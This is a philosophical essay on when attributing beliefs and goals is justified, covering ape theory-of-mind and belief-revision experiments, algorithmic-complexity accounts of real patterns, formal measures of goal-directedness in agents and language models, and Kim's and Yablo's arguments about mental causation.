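Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk have a general objection to experiments on whether apes think about other minds. In one such experiment, published in 2000, Brian Hare and colleagues put two pieces of food between a subordinate chimpanzee and a dominant one. Both animals could see one piece, but a barrier hid the other from the dominant. The subordinates tended to go for the hidden piece. Hare's team inferred that the subordinates knew what the dominant could and couldn't see.

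Povinelli and Vonk replied that a chimpanzee can't observe seeing. It can observe that a rival is facing some food with nothing in the way, infer that the rival sees the food, and predict that the rival will take it. But it could also make that prediction directly from the observation, using a rule that rivals take food they are facing with nothing in the way. Either way, the chimpanzee needs to notice the same visible facts and makes the same prediction, so an experimenter couldn't measure any difference. The same goes for any other experiment in which the ape judges what someone sees or knows by visible signs.

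Knowing the rule would itself be impressive, since it covers rivals and foods the chimpanzee has never met. A chimpanzee that uses it also has expectations that may be wrong. Povinelli and Vonk are therefore saying that chimpanzees' beliefs may all be about behaviour, not that chimpanzees lack beliefs.

One reply is that a single thought about seeing could replace many separate rules about barriers, turned backs, closed eyes and so on. Bennett's unity condition requires this sort of advantage. The reply is fair against someone who invents a new rule after each result, but less effective if a chimpanzee could have one fairly general rule about unobstructed lines between faces and food.

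Povinelli and Vonk also described an experiment that would answer their objection, and Heyes had proposed a similar one in 1998. The animal first wears two visors that look different from the outside, one that it can see through and one that it can't. It then watches people wearing them. It has never seen how anyone behaves in either visor, so it can't have learned a rule about that behavior. If it treats the two people differently, it must be using its own experience of seeing and not seeing.

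### A man, a costume and two haystacks

Until 2016, apes had generally failed tests of whether they understand that someone can be wrong about where an object is. Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues then tried a method used with human infants, which only requires the animal to watch a film. They recorded where chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans looked while watching it.

In the film, a person in a gorilla-like costume hits a man and hides in one of two haystacks while the man watches. While the man is away fetching a stick, the costumed figure moves to the other haystack and then runs away. The man comes back and walks towards the haystacks. Of the 30 apes that then looked at either haystack, 20 looked first at the one where he would wrongly expect to find the figure. In a second film, about a stolen stone and two boxes, 17 of 22 did the equivalent. If the apes had been looking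 at random, a split at least as uneven as the first would occur about one time in ten, and a split at least as uneven as the second about one time in sixty.

The experimenters had anticipated some simple explanations. The apes couldn't have relied on the figure's actual location, since it had left. Always looking at the last hiding place wouldn't have worked either, because that was the right answer in one version of each film but not in another. Heyes suggested that the man's appearance might merely remind the apes of where the object had been when he was last on screen. In 2017, Krupenye and colleagues replaced him with a moving shape of a similar colour, and the apes no longer looked reliably at the expected place.

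This evidence counts against Heyes's suggestion but not against Povinelli and Vonk. The apes could be using the rule that people look for an object where it was when they last faced it. This rule predicts every look in both films, and a lifetime among keepers and other apes would give the apes many chances to learn it.

Kano, Krupenye and colleagues tried to exclude this rule in 2019, with 47 apes and a version of the visor experiment. Each ape first had experience with a barrier that looked solid from a distance. The barrier was solid for some apes and see-through from close up for the others. All of them then watched a film in which a man went behind a similar barrier while somebody moved an object he wanted. The apes that had experienced the solid barrier tended to look where the man would wrongly expect the object to be, and the others did not.

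Both groups saw the same man do the same things in front of the same barrier, so a rule based only on what is visible in the film cannot explain why they looked in different places. The hypothesis that apes work out what others can see from what they themselves could see predicted the difference. A critic can still suppose that the apes had learned something about their own behaviour, for instance that they lose track of things when behind this barrier, and had extended it to the man. But an ape that did this would already be treating another individual as like itself in what it can keep track of, which is much of what mind-reading was supposed to involve.

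The looking results may also be unreliable. The 2019 study partly replicates the earlier one, but much the same team did both. Louisa Kulke and colleagues reported in 2018 that several tests of this type mostly failed to replicate in human adults. In 2021 Dora Kampis and colleagues, including two researchers from the infant study on which the ape films were based, couldn't reproduce that study's result in two laboratories. However, Taketsugu Hayashi and colleagues reported in 2020 that macaques also look where someone with a false belief would go, and that they stopped doing so when the experimenters silenced part of the frontal cortex. The barrier study has the best design for answering Povinelli and Vonk, but an independent replication would strengthen the case more than another variation.

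### Chimpanzees that change their minds

The most direct recent evidence that apes have beliefs of their own comes from *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues, 2025). The University of St Andrews' *Chimpanzees Rationally Revise Their Beliefs* (2025) describes the basic design. An experimenter gave a chimpanzee some evidence that food was in one box, then some evidence that it was in another. The evidence was either weak (the sound of something rattling when the experimenter shook the box) or strong (a look inside). The chimpanzee chose a box after the first piece of evidence and could choose again after the second.

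The chimpanzees tended to switch when strong evidence followed weak evidence, and to stay with their first choice when weak evidence followed strong. The Particle.news article *Study Finds Chimpanzees Revise Beliefs When Stronger Evidence Emerges* reported that twenty chimpanzees at a Ugandan sanctuary took part and chose in line with the evidence on about 80% of trials.

The experimenters compared these choices with a formal model of rational belief revision and with simpler strategies. An animal that always follows the latest cue would switch in both orders, and one that sticks to its first impression would never switch, so neither strategy fits the choices. The rational model multiplies odds. Suppose the rattle makes it twice as likely that the food is in the first box as in the second, and the look inside makes the second box twenty times as likely as the first. Combining the two cues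 makes the second box ten times as likely, whichever cue comes first, so a rational chimpanzee should choose it.

However, multiplying odds is equivalent to adding their logarithms. The rattle adds about 0.7 to the first box and the look inside adds about 3 to the second, and the animal goes to the box with the higher total. A theorist of associative learning could accept this, since it requires only that the sight of food attract a chimpanzee more strongly than the sound. The rational model and the associative account predict the same choices in both orders, so a good fit to the rational model doesn't show that the chimpanzees were weighing evidence.

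The later experiments were better at separating belief from association. In one, the chimpanzees had strong evidence for one of three boxes, weak evidence for another and none for the third. When the experimenter took away the box with strong evidence, they tended to choose the one with weak evidence, so they hadn't simply forgotten everything except the most striking cue. They would make the same choice if they were only adding up each box's attractions. But the chimpanzees also distinguished repeated evidence from new evidence of the same kind, whereas on the simplest version of the additive explanation, a second rattle should add as much attraction as the first.

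The most informative experiment undermined evidence that the chimpanzees already had. After a chimpanzee chose a box because it rattled, the experimenter revealed either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which couldn't. In a visual version, what looked like food might turn out to be only a picture. The chimpanzees switched boxes more often when the discovery explained away their evidence. Neither a stone nor a leaf is food, so a chimpanzee that only tallied attractive and unattractive cues would have no reason to treat them differently. A chimpanzee that inferred from the noise that the box contained food would have a reason, if it knew what stones sound like.

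Schleihauf and colleagues take their results to show that chimpanzees evaluate their evidence reflectively. In a comment published by ScienceAlert, Schleihauf said this means being "really aware why you hold certain beliefs". The chimpanzees' response to the stone does not require such awareness. A chimpanzee might think only that the stone made the noise, so there may be no food in there, and go to the other box. It need not think about its own beliefs or its reasons for them. The experiment is therefore better evidence that chimpanzees have beliefs than that they think about them, and it provides no evidence about whether they ascribe beliefs to anyone else.

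A critic could resist even the first conclusion by saying that sanctuary chimpanzees have heard stones many times and have learned that food doesn't follow a rattle when a stone is visible. If the experimenters repeated the test with an unfamiliar object, the critic could say that it resembled a stone. No single experiment can rule out this kind of reply, because a critic who has seen the result can always think of a learning history that would have produced it. But each new history has to fit one more result, and the extra assumptions count against the associative explanation, just as extra parameters did in the case of the begging chimpanzees. We should give the most weight to results that the belief hypothesis predicted in advance, in situations where the animal had no chance to learn the response.

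Even a long series of such results would count only against particular theories of learning. None of these experiments compares the belief explanation with a complete account of what happened in the chimpanzee's brain between the appearance of the stone and the move to the other box.

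## Whether the two kinds of description can be compared by a formal score

An explanation by belief would be easier to compare with a complete account of a brain if one scale applied to both. Akaike's score compares explanations by fit and number of parameters, but "it wants food" and a wiring diagram don't have comparable lists of parameters. Several researchers have compared length instead, treating each description as a computer program that produces the behaviour and asking which program is shorter.

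### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. As Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) explain in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a string of ten thousand 1s has very low complexity, because a one-line loop prints it. Ten thousand coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. Kolmogorov complexity makes precise Dennett's idea that a pattern lets us describe data in fewer bits than the bit map uses.

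The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. If x is a photograph and y is its negative, K(x) may be millions of bits, but K(x|y) is tiny because the program only has to swap light and dark.

These lengths depend on the programming language, but the complexities of a string in any two languages differ by at most a constant. Suppose the shortest Java program for x is 5,000 bits long. Someone who prefers LISP can write a LISP program that translates Java and put it in front of the Java program. The result is longer only by the length of the translator, which is the same for every x. This constant hardly matters for very long strings, but it can determine which of two descriptions is shorter when their lengths are close.

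No program can work out K for every string. In practice, researchers get a rough upper limit from compression software such as gzip.

### Patterns that add nothing

In 2007, the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross proposed a non-redundancy principle, under which the real patterns are exactly those we need to reconstruct the data completely. Suñé and Martínez argue in *Real patterns and indispensability* that Ladyman and Ross's definition of a real pattern doesn't enforce this principle. In simplified form, the definition is that a pattern is real if knowing it shortens the description of some data and no simpler pattern is enough to reproduce all of the data.

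Suppose the data consist of a random 600-megabyte string written out twice, and A1 is the first third of that string. Someone who already has A1 can describe the data in 400 megabytes instead of 600, so A1 rightly counts as a real pattern. Now suppose Q is A1 plus 200 megabytes of unrelated noise. Having Q shortens the description by the same amount as having A1, and nothing simpler than Q can reproduce all the data, because that takes 600 megabytes. So Q also meets the definition, noise included.

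Suñé and Martínez propose comparing patterns with each other. For data D, a pattern Q is dispensable if there is another pattern P such that

K(D | P, Q) = K(D | P) and K(P) < K(Q).

In words, Q is dispensable if P is simpler and learning Q doesn't help someone who already knows P. A pattern is real if it carries information about some data and isn't dispensable for them. Q therefore isn't real, because A1 is simpler and Q adds no information to it. The same reasoning rules out the lectern's desire to stay where it is. Suñé and Martínez add that the data must come from the world. Otherwise anyone could turn a random string into a real pattern by writing it twice and calling the result data.

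### What a complete mechanism leaves to describe

Let B be a complete record of what an animal or machine does, M a complete description of its mechanism, and I a record of everything that reaches its senses. (If chance affects the mechanism, I can include the outcomes of the chance events.) A program that can read M and I only has to run the mechanism on the inputs to print B, so

K(B | M, I) ≈ 0.

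The few remaining bits are the instruction to run it. Now let P be the best available description of the system's beliefs and desires. P can't shorten a description that already has almost no length, so

K(B | M, I, P) ≈ K(B | M, I).

A belief pattern adds no information to a complete description of the mechanism, M. The derivation uses no facts about brains, and it applies to people as much as to thermostats. This holds even if someone extracts the beliefs by analyzing the mechanism, because whatever a program computes from M contains no more information than M and the program together.

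But this doesn't make beliefs dispensable by Suñé and Martínez's definition, which also requires the pattern that replaces them to be simpler. A complete description of Mrs Gardner's brain would presumably be vastly longer than "she wants wine with dinner", so it can't make the desire dispensable. Some shorter pattern still might, as the rule about 66 and 70 degrees does for the simple thermostat's beliefs.

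So whether attributing beliefs is justified depends on whether simplicity counts as well as information. Bennett and Dennett both thought that simplicity should count, or at least that grouping many cases together should. Anyone who uses the derivation to argue against attributing beliefs has to explain why simplicity shouldn't count.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) gives a method for calculating how probable each kind of description is, given what a system did. We describe a system as a "device" when we directly specify which outputs follow which inputs, and as an "agent" when we specify a goal and the best actions for reaching it. The same system can have both descriptions.

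1. Take a large family of devices and give each a starting weight. Each device assigns some probability to the system's actual outputs. Multiply each probability by the device's weight and add up the results. Call the total M_d.
2. Do the same for a family of agents with different goals. An agent usually takes one of the best actions for its goal, but sometimes makes a mistake. Call the total M_g.
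3. Start with even odds between the two families. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system is an agent is M_g / (M_g + M_d).

The method uses whole families of rules because a large enough family nearly always contains some rule that fits perfectly in hindsight. The weights must add up to one, so each rule in a larger family starts with less weight.

Orseau and colleagues scored both kinds of description on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. In a device description, the triangle responds only to what is in the next square and to the direction of its last move, which gives 24 possible situations and about 10¹⁴ different rules. In an agent description, it knows the map and wants one of the four balloons. The score for each kind is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the whole path, so lower is better, and each point of difference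 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

An invented example shows how the scores are calculated. The triangle moves right ten times along a corridor, towards a distant balloon, with the other three balloons behind it. If every error rate is equally likely, an agent that wants this balloon has a 1 in 11 chance of making all ten moves correctly. Since this is one of four possible goals, averaging over the agents gives the path a probability of about 1/44, which is a score of 3.8. A device rule has to cover only the situation in which the triangle has just moved right and the way is clear. A similar average over possible rules gives the path a probability of 1/286, which is a score of 5.7.

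Now suppose the corridor turns a corner after five moves. The agents' score stays at 3.8, because going round the corner is the way to the balloon. But a device rule now has to cover three situations, so the devices' score worsens to 9.0. The goal unifies the behaviour across these situations, which is what Bennett wanted beliefs and desires to do.

### Which paths look purposeful

These are the scores from five of the comparisons that Orseau and colleagues made:

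| What the triangle does | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaches a balloon by a slow route | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Changes target, agents keep one goal | 64.49 | 92.14 |
| Changes target, agents may switch goals | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Moves at random | 141.64 | 144.11 |

On the straight path, the difference of 6.85 makes the agent description about 940 times as probable as the device description. On the slow route, the triangle took 66 moves when 36 would have been enough. It still counts as an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach and few other explanations would account for the triangle getting there.

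The device description wins when the triangle runs in circles or turns whenever it meets a wall. The published figures for both paths are inconsistent, but the margin is wide whichever figures are right. For the wall-follower, the scores imply a margin of 25.46, but the paper's table gives 17.24. For the circles, the scores imply 19.47 and the table gives 19.40.

When the triangle moves at random, the method gives a 92% probability that it is a device. But giving each of the four options an equal chance on each of the hundred moves would score 138.6, which is better than either family's score. The 92% means only that the device family did slightly less badly than the other, because the method has to divide all the probability between the two families even when neither describes the system well.

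The change of target matters most for belief. The triangle heads for one balloon and then turns towards another. The device description scores better if each agent must keep one goal throughout, because half the path then looks like a series of mistakes. If agents may switch goals, the agent description scores better by 34 points.

The method penalizes each switch in desire, because otherwise an observer could explain anything by inventing a new desire for every move. At the twentieth move, for example, the penalty for a switch is about 4.4 points, while the penalty for treating a move as a pure guess is only 1.4. An explanation that switches at every move therefore scores worse than guessing, but a single switch that makes sense of twenty later moves improves the overall score. The penalty quantifies Bennett's requirement that desires stay fairly steady.

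### When computing is free

The results depend on which devices are included. In principle, Orseau and colleagues would like to include every possible program. A program of ℓ bits would get a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff introduced this kind of weighting in the 1960s.

One of these programs combines a particular goal with a planner, which works out the best action for any goal. It does exactly what an agent with that goal would do, but it counts as a device because it maps inputs to outputs. If the agent description takes ℓ bits and the planner takes c bits, this program takes about ℓ + c bits. The agent description can therefore be at most about c bits shorter than the shortest device description, however long the system is observed and however complex its behaviour.

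The size of this constant, c, depends on the programming language. If planning is a built-in command, c is only a few bits and the agent description has almost no advantage. But whether a dog wants food presumably does not depend on which programming language we choose.

However, a program that contains a planner is not obviously a mechanistic description. It predicts the dog's behavior by computing what an agent that wanted dinner would do, and the dog's brain may work differently. Someone who uses the program is arguably giving an intentional explanation in another notation. To exclude such programs, a theorist would have to say which programs involve beliefs and desires, which is the question the score was meant to avoid.

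Orseau and colleagues consider penalizing computing time as well as length. Under a weighting called the speed prior, slow programs get less weight, so a device description loses weight for every step its planner takes. An agent description has no such penalty, because the method assumes that agents can find their best actions. Orseau and colleagues noticed that this could make everything look like an agent, and they suggest compensating by counting the length of each goal twice. That might work, but the method gives no reason for choosing two as the multiplier.

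In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) account for limited computing power by considering only programs that finish within some time T. Among these, they look for the program that minimises the sum of its own length and the number of bits needed to specify the data given the program. They call the length of this program the data's epiplexity, which measures how much structure an observer with that much computing power can find.

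In Conway's Game of Life, for example, an observer who lacks the computing power to apply Conway's rule to every cell has to learn about gliders and other objects, and so finds more structure than an observer who can apply it. For such a limited observer, the best description of a chess player built in Life might likewise include beliefs, but nobody has calculated whether it does.

This gives intentional explanation an advantage over an exact simulation, but the advantage depends on the value of T. This dependence is acceptable on the evidential reading of the indispensability test, because what we are justified in saying can depend on what we can calculate. It is a bigger problem for the constitutive reading, because unless one value of T is special, the same system could have beliefs at one level of computing power and none at another. That raises again the question of whom beliefs are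 indispensable to.

### AlphaGo's weights and AlphaGo's goal

AlphaGo, the Go program that DeepMind described in 2016, contains a neural policy, a trained neural network that maps what a system observes to what it does. The network can play well even without searching through possible continuations. Orseau and colleagues point out that a mechanical description of it would consist mostly of the network's weights, a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while the intentional description is just that it wants to win at Go. They contrast this with a thermostat, for which the mechanical description ("start heating when it is too cold") and the intentional one ("keep the temperature near the setting") are about equally simple.

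The two descriptions don't predict the same amount. If the network always plays the move it rates highest, its weights determine every move exactly. Knowing its goal only lets us predict good moves, and several may be equally good. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the weights take 100 million bits to write down, and that someone who knows the goal still needs two bits per move to record which good move the network chose. The goal then gives the shorter description for the first 50 million moves, and the weights do after that. Which description is shorter therefore depends on how many moves the network has played, which seems irrelevant to whether it wants to win.

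The weights may also have a much shorter description than they appear to. Finzi and colleagues discuss AlphaZero, a later program that learned from the rules and a training procedure, with no human games. The rules and procedure are short, and anyone with unlimited computing power could use them to repeat the training and recover the weights, so the weights have low Kolmogorov complexity. Finzi and colleagues think it clearly misses the point to conclude that AlphaZero learned almost nothing, and this is one of their reasons for limiting computing power.

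It also weakens my earlier defence of beliefs against a complete mechanism.

That defence relied on the description of the mechanism being far longer than the description of the beliefs, which may not be true if a short recipe generates the mechanism. For AlphaZero, the defence holds only if we count computing time as well as length.

### Scoring a mouse against chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposed a measure based on Dennett's idea that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior. The measure is how much better we can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

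In the paper's example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which contains cheese. It can smell which one, and it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The measure considers hypothetical mice of every level of competence that want cheese and are otherwise as random as possible, and selects the one that best predicts the real mouse. Here, that one also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The average log probability it assigns to the real mouse's choices is −0.50. Random guessing gets −0.69, so the real mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

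MacDermott and colleagues also tested the measure on a small grid with a cliff along one edge and wind that sometimes blows the player off course. The score fell as they made the player's moves more random. It also fell when they enlarged the target area, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it.

For the indispensability test, the main problem is that the measure compares a goal only with chance. If a room is equally likely to be too cold or too warm, a thermostat that always chooses correctly between heating and not heating scores 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse. The measure doesn't test whether a simple rule about temperatures would predict the thermostat's choices just as well. Orseau and colleagues' older method is closer to the indispensability test in this respect, because it compares the goal-based description with a mechanistic one.

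The score also depends on what the goal can be about. Anything that behaves in a fixed way gets the maximum score for the goal of making exactly the movements it makes. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards effects on the world rather than towards the text it produces.

### If everything can count as an agent

That trivial goal is the basis of a more general doubt. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) describe a system only by its outward behaviour, then look for a goal and an imagined environment that would make this behaviour the best possible. The imagined environment stands for the system's beliefs and need not resemble the real one.

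*Formalising the intentional stance 1* shows that every system can be interpreted as acting optimally for some goal and environment. For instance, if nothing the system does can affect its success, every behaviour is optimal. A companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), proves the stronger result that for every deterministic system, there is an environment and goal for which its behaviour is the only optimal one. The proof uses an environment in which the system can no longer succeed once it does anything else. On this interpretation, a falling stone believes that it will permanently fail unless it falls exactly as it does.

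McGregor and colleagues doubt that anyone can tell agents from non-agents by their behaviour, even in principle, and they name Orseau and colleagues' method as one target of this criticism. But they admit that their own framework can't yet rank one interpretation above another, and that trivial interpretations will rarely be useful.

Orseau and colleagues can reply that their method does rank interpretations. Describing the goal "do exactly this" takes about as many bits as describing the behaviour itself, so attributing that goal to a stone doesn't shorten the description. This answers the objection that the method will classify everything as an agent. But the two kinds of description then score almost equally, because each can imitate the other by adding a fixed number of bits. A device description can include a planner that reproduces an agent's behaviour, and an agent description can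 include the goal of doing exactly what a given device does. If every program and every goal is allowed and computation isn't penalised, neither description can be shorter than the other by more than a constant.

Orseau and colleagues could reach clear verdicts in the gridworld because they allowed only four simple goals and only devices that respond to the next square and the last move. Those limits are sensible for a triangle on a grid. For a chimpanzee or a large neural network, someone would have to choose the limits, and that choice could determine the result.

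Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that an observer can interpret anything that keeps a situation within acceptable limits as having beliefs about its environment. This includes a doorstop, but its "belief" never changes because it has only one state, whereas a detective's beliefs change with every clue. Virgo and colleagues consider the doorstop interpretation trivial and the detective interpretation nontrivial. This difference could be a basis for a better ranking, but they leave a numerical measure of it to future work.

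### Measures for language models

More recent measures mostly concern language models, and they separate motivation from ability. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Everitt and colleagues first use small subtasks to estimate what a model can do, then check how fully it uses those abilities in a larger task. A model that can measure carefully but takes too few measurements would score low, while a less able model that uses its abilities fully would score high. This improves on counting successes, but it assumes that we already know the goal, and it doesn't compare an explanation based on that goal with a mechanistic one.

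Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and researchers have to decide which goals to consider before they can calculate a score. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system. That conclusion seems too strong, since how well a model fits can be an objective fact, as Dennett said of the intentional stance. But their examples do show that a high score for one goal can leave open which of several similar goals the system has.

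*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem. In its experiment, the language model GPT-OSS-20B had to find its way to a goal square on a grid, which in one version also contained a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key on 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its inefficient moves took it towards the key. These moves are mistakes if the square is the only goal considered, but they could also be evidence of a second goal, or of a habit of collecting keys learned from text about games. Arghal and colleagues say there is still no established method for attributing goals to such systems, and they combined their behavioural scores with a search for a map of the grid inside the model.

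## Whether a complete mechanism makes the belief explanation redundant

Suppose researchers finish the work that Arghal and colleagues began, and trace every step by which a language model gets from a description of the grid to its next move. Many people would feel that there was no longer any question about what the model wants or believes, because nothing would be left for a desire or a belief to explain. The redundancy argument turns this reaction into a general claim:

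1. A complete description of a system's mechanism explains everything the system does.
2. If one explanation covers everything a system does, a further explanation that mentions beliefs adds nothing.
3. Nobody should ascribe beliefs that add nothing to the explanation of what a system does.
4. So nobody who has a complete description of a system's mechanism should ascribe beliefs to it.

The first premise is true by the definition of "complete", and the third is close to the indispensability test itself, so the dispute is about the second. If "adds nothing" means only that attributing beliefs can't improve a prediction that is already perfect, the second premise is true, but one explanation may still be much simpler than the other. Defenders of the argument usually make the stronger claim that beliefs would have nothing left to cause.

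### Kim's argument about causes

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim made the best-known case for this stronger claim. Suppose that activity in Maria's motor cortex, given the state of the rest of her body, is enough to make her arm reach for the cupboard door. Then the movement doesn't require her belief about the biscuits as a further cause. The belief might be a second sufficient cause, as when two snipers' bullets hit the same victim at the same moment, but it would be very odd if that happened every time anyone acted. So either the belief is nothing over and above the physical cause, or it doesn't cause the movement at all.

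Yablo's *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers* illustrates the reasoning with a boy from a Ray Bradbury novel who orders his town to wake up at dawn. The courthouse clock booms, but its cogwheels had already guaranteed that it would, so the boy's orders made no difference. The principle seems to be that if factors distinct from X guarantee an outcome, X is causally irrelevant to it. But the boy also points at the sky, and his nerves and muscles guarantee that his finger moves. By the same principle, his decision to point was causally irrelevant to the movement.

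Kim argued against the popular view that mental states depend on physical states without being identical or reducible to them. He thought beliefs could cause things only if they were reducible to physical states, and that they probably were, so he did not conclude that people have no beliefs.

His argument also doesn't depend on anyone knowing the mechanism, because a sufficient physical cause would leave nothing for a belief to cause even if nobody had discovered it. The argument therefore can't explain why beliefs should become redundant only once engineers fully understand a network, and it applies to brains as much as to networks.

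### Two conditions for a successful argument

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines the argument that language models have no mental states because they only multiply matrices or predict the next word. According to the paper, this argument works only if the mechanistic explanation competes with the mental one, so that anyone who accepts the first has to reject the second, and is also the better explanation.

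Most people don't think the first condition holds for human beings. A physiologist who traces the signals to Maria's arm has not refuted her brother's claim that she wants a biscuit. Someone who thinks that matrix multiplication rules out beliefs in a network must either accept the same conclusion about people or explain what makes networks different. Kim's argument gives a reason to think that the explanations compete, but not a reason to treat networks differently. Many philosophers would rather accept that actions have two sufficient causes than deny that beliefs cause them. Jerry Fodor wrote that it would be "the end of the world" if his wanting something weren't literally responsible for his reaching for it.

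Engineers can read every number in a network, while nobody can yet do the equivalent for a brain. But as with Nozick's Martians, this difference is in what the observers can find out, not in the system they are observing.

Some philosophers are willing to deny that humans have beliefs. Paul Churchland argued in 1981 that beliefs and desires may not exist, but his main reason was that the everyday theory of them explains too little. It explains hardly anything about sleep, memory or mental illness, for example. This objection would have force even if nobody ever completed a description of the brain.

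Mechanistic and mental explanations sometimes compete. If a language model writes that it is in pain, its training on many human descriptions of pain may fully explain the sentence, whether or not the model feels anything. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that this explanation plausibly competes with the idea that the model is conscious. They think reasoning is different. A model that has to predict the next word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" faces a logic problem, and one way to get good at such problems is to learn to reason. So the fact that a model was trained to predict words doesn't show that it can't reason.

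### Which explanation is better?

Even when two explanations compete, the one that mentions fewer things is better only if they are otherwise equally good. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that "it's just matrix multiplication" is a poor explanation because it fits any output and predicts none. Suppose a model reads a story in which Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is out of the room, and correctly answers that Sally will look in the old place. The hypothesis that the model can work out what other people believe predicts that it will also pass different tests of the same ability. The prediction that it will fail as soon as somebody changes the details of the story comes from another hypothesis, that the model relies on superficial patterns. Matrix multiplication is compatible with both hypotheses.

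This is a good reply to the slogan but not to the redundancy argument, which assumes a complete mechanism. Someone with all the model's weights and enough time can calculate its exact answer to any story. But, as McCarthy noted about program listings, such calculations don't produce a general statement, however many are done. The right general statement here might well be that the model keeps track of what the characters believe.

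Grzankowski and colleagues describe these debunking arguments as mirror images of arguments from indispensability, which infer that a system has some mental state because its behaviour can't be explained properly without it. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) assesses one such argument for credences, or degrees of confidence. Some language models can navigate a simulated environment with commands such as "move left", and then describe its layout. Perhaps the best explanation is that these models are more confident of some claims about the layout than of others.

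Keeling and Street find this plausible but inconclusive, because the models might do the task by picking up statistical patterns in language. Researchers can also use a model's internal activity as it processes a statement to predict, better than chance, whether the statement is true. Keeling and Street reply that such predictions would be possible even if the activity reflected a desire, if the model's desires happened to correlate with the truth.

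Every network has a mechanism sufficient to produce its behaviour, so an indispensability argument for attributing beliefs can never succeed if "indispensable" means that no such mechanism exists. It can succeed if "indispensable" means that no other explanation covers the same range of behaviour as simply. In that sense, a complete mechanism doesn't by itself make the belief explanation redundant, because the two explanations still have to be compared for range and simplicity.

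### Money, a peg and a pigeon

Fodor (1974) gave a general reason to expect explanations above the level of physics to be worth having. He accepted that everything psychologists study is also part of the subject matter of physics, but denied that psychological theories must therefore reduce to physical ones. In economics, for example, every payment is a physical event, but Fodor pointed out that one payment may involve strings of wampum (shell beads), another dollar bills and another a signature on a cheque (recounted in Elffers, 2019, *Linguistics as a "special science"*). A law about payments groups together events that a physicist would have no reason to group. Fodor called sciences like economics and psychology "special sciences".

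Hilary Putnam made a similar point in the 1970s with a wooden peg. A board has a square hole one inch across and a round hole one inch in diameter. A square peg fifteen-sixteenths of an inch on each side goes through the square hole but not the round one. To explain this, it is enough to know that the peg and board are rigid, that the peg's side is shorter than an inch and that its diagonal, about 1.33 inches, is longer. This explanation also covers pegs made of steel or ice. Calculating the paths of all the particles in the peg and the board could in principle explain the result too, but only for this peg.

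Putnam thought the calculation was a terrible explanation, if it was one at all. Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, criticises Putnam and Fodor for concluding too quickly from examples like these that reductionism fails. The calculation is tedious, but it does explain why this peg went through this hole. That seems right, so the example shows only that the geometrical explanation has an advantage, not that the physical one fails.

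Yablo applies the same idea to causes. The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021) describes the example of a pigeon called Sophie, who has learned to peck only at red targets. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. Saying that she pecked because the target was scarlet would be misleading, since she would have pecked at a crimson one too. Yablo says that the red colour caused her to peck and that the scarlet colour, strictly speaking, did not. A cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning specific enough to produce the effect but no more specific than the effect requires.

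Yablo uses the pigeon to answer Kim's argument in two steps. First, a target's being scarlet doesn't compete with its being red, because being scarlet is one way of being red. The cogwheels and the boy's orders, by contrast, are unrelated. Second, if Maria's belief is related to her brain state as red is to scarlet, the belief is the better candidate for the cause, because she would still have gone to the cupboard if the same belief had involved slightly different neurons.

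Critics have attacked both steps. *Crimson brain, red mind* argues that beliefs aren't related to brain states as colours are to their shades. Nothing can be both scarlet and crimson all over, so if the analogy held, the different physical forms of one mental state would also exclude each other. The paper denies that they do. In *Disproportional mental causation*, Tiehen (2011) argues that some mental causes are not proportional to their effects. For example, Maria's desire for a biscuit surely helps to cause the exact path her hand takes, but a different brain state with the same desire might have produced a slightly different path. Tiehen concludes that it is better to deny that mental and physical causes compete than to use proportionality to choose between them. If Tiehen is right, the redundancy argument fails earlier than Yablo thought.

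### Does this rescue beliefs?

The peg and the pigeon are good evidence against the second premise of the redundancy argument, because they show that an explanation can add something to a complete physical account by identifying which details made no difference. But the peg has no beliefs, and its shape explains its behaviour. Similarly, a thermostat's switch closes because the temperature has fallen to 66 degrees, which is a more proportional cause than the positions of all the molecules in the metal strip. So the case for higher-level explanation supports Bennett's rule about the thermostat just as well as it supports McCarthy's attribution of beliefs to it.

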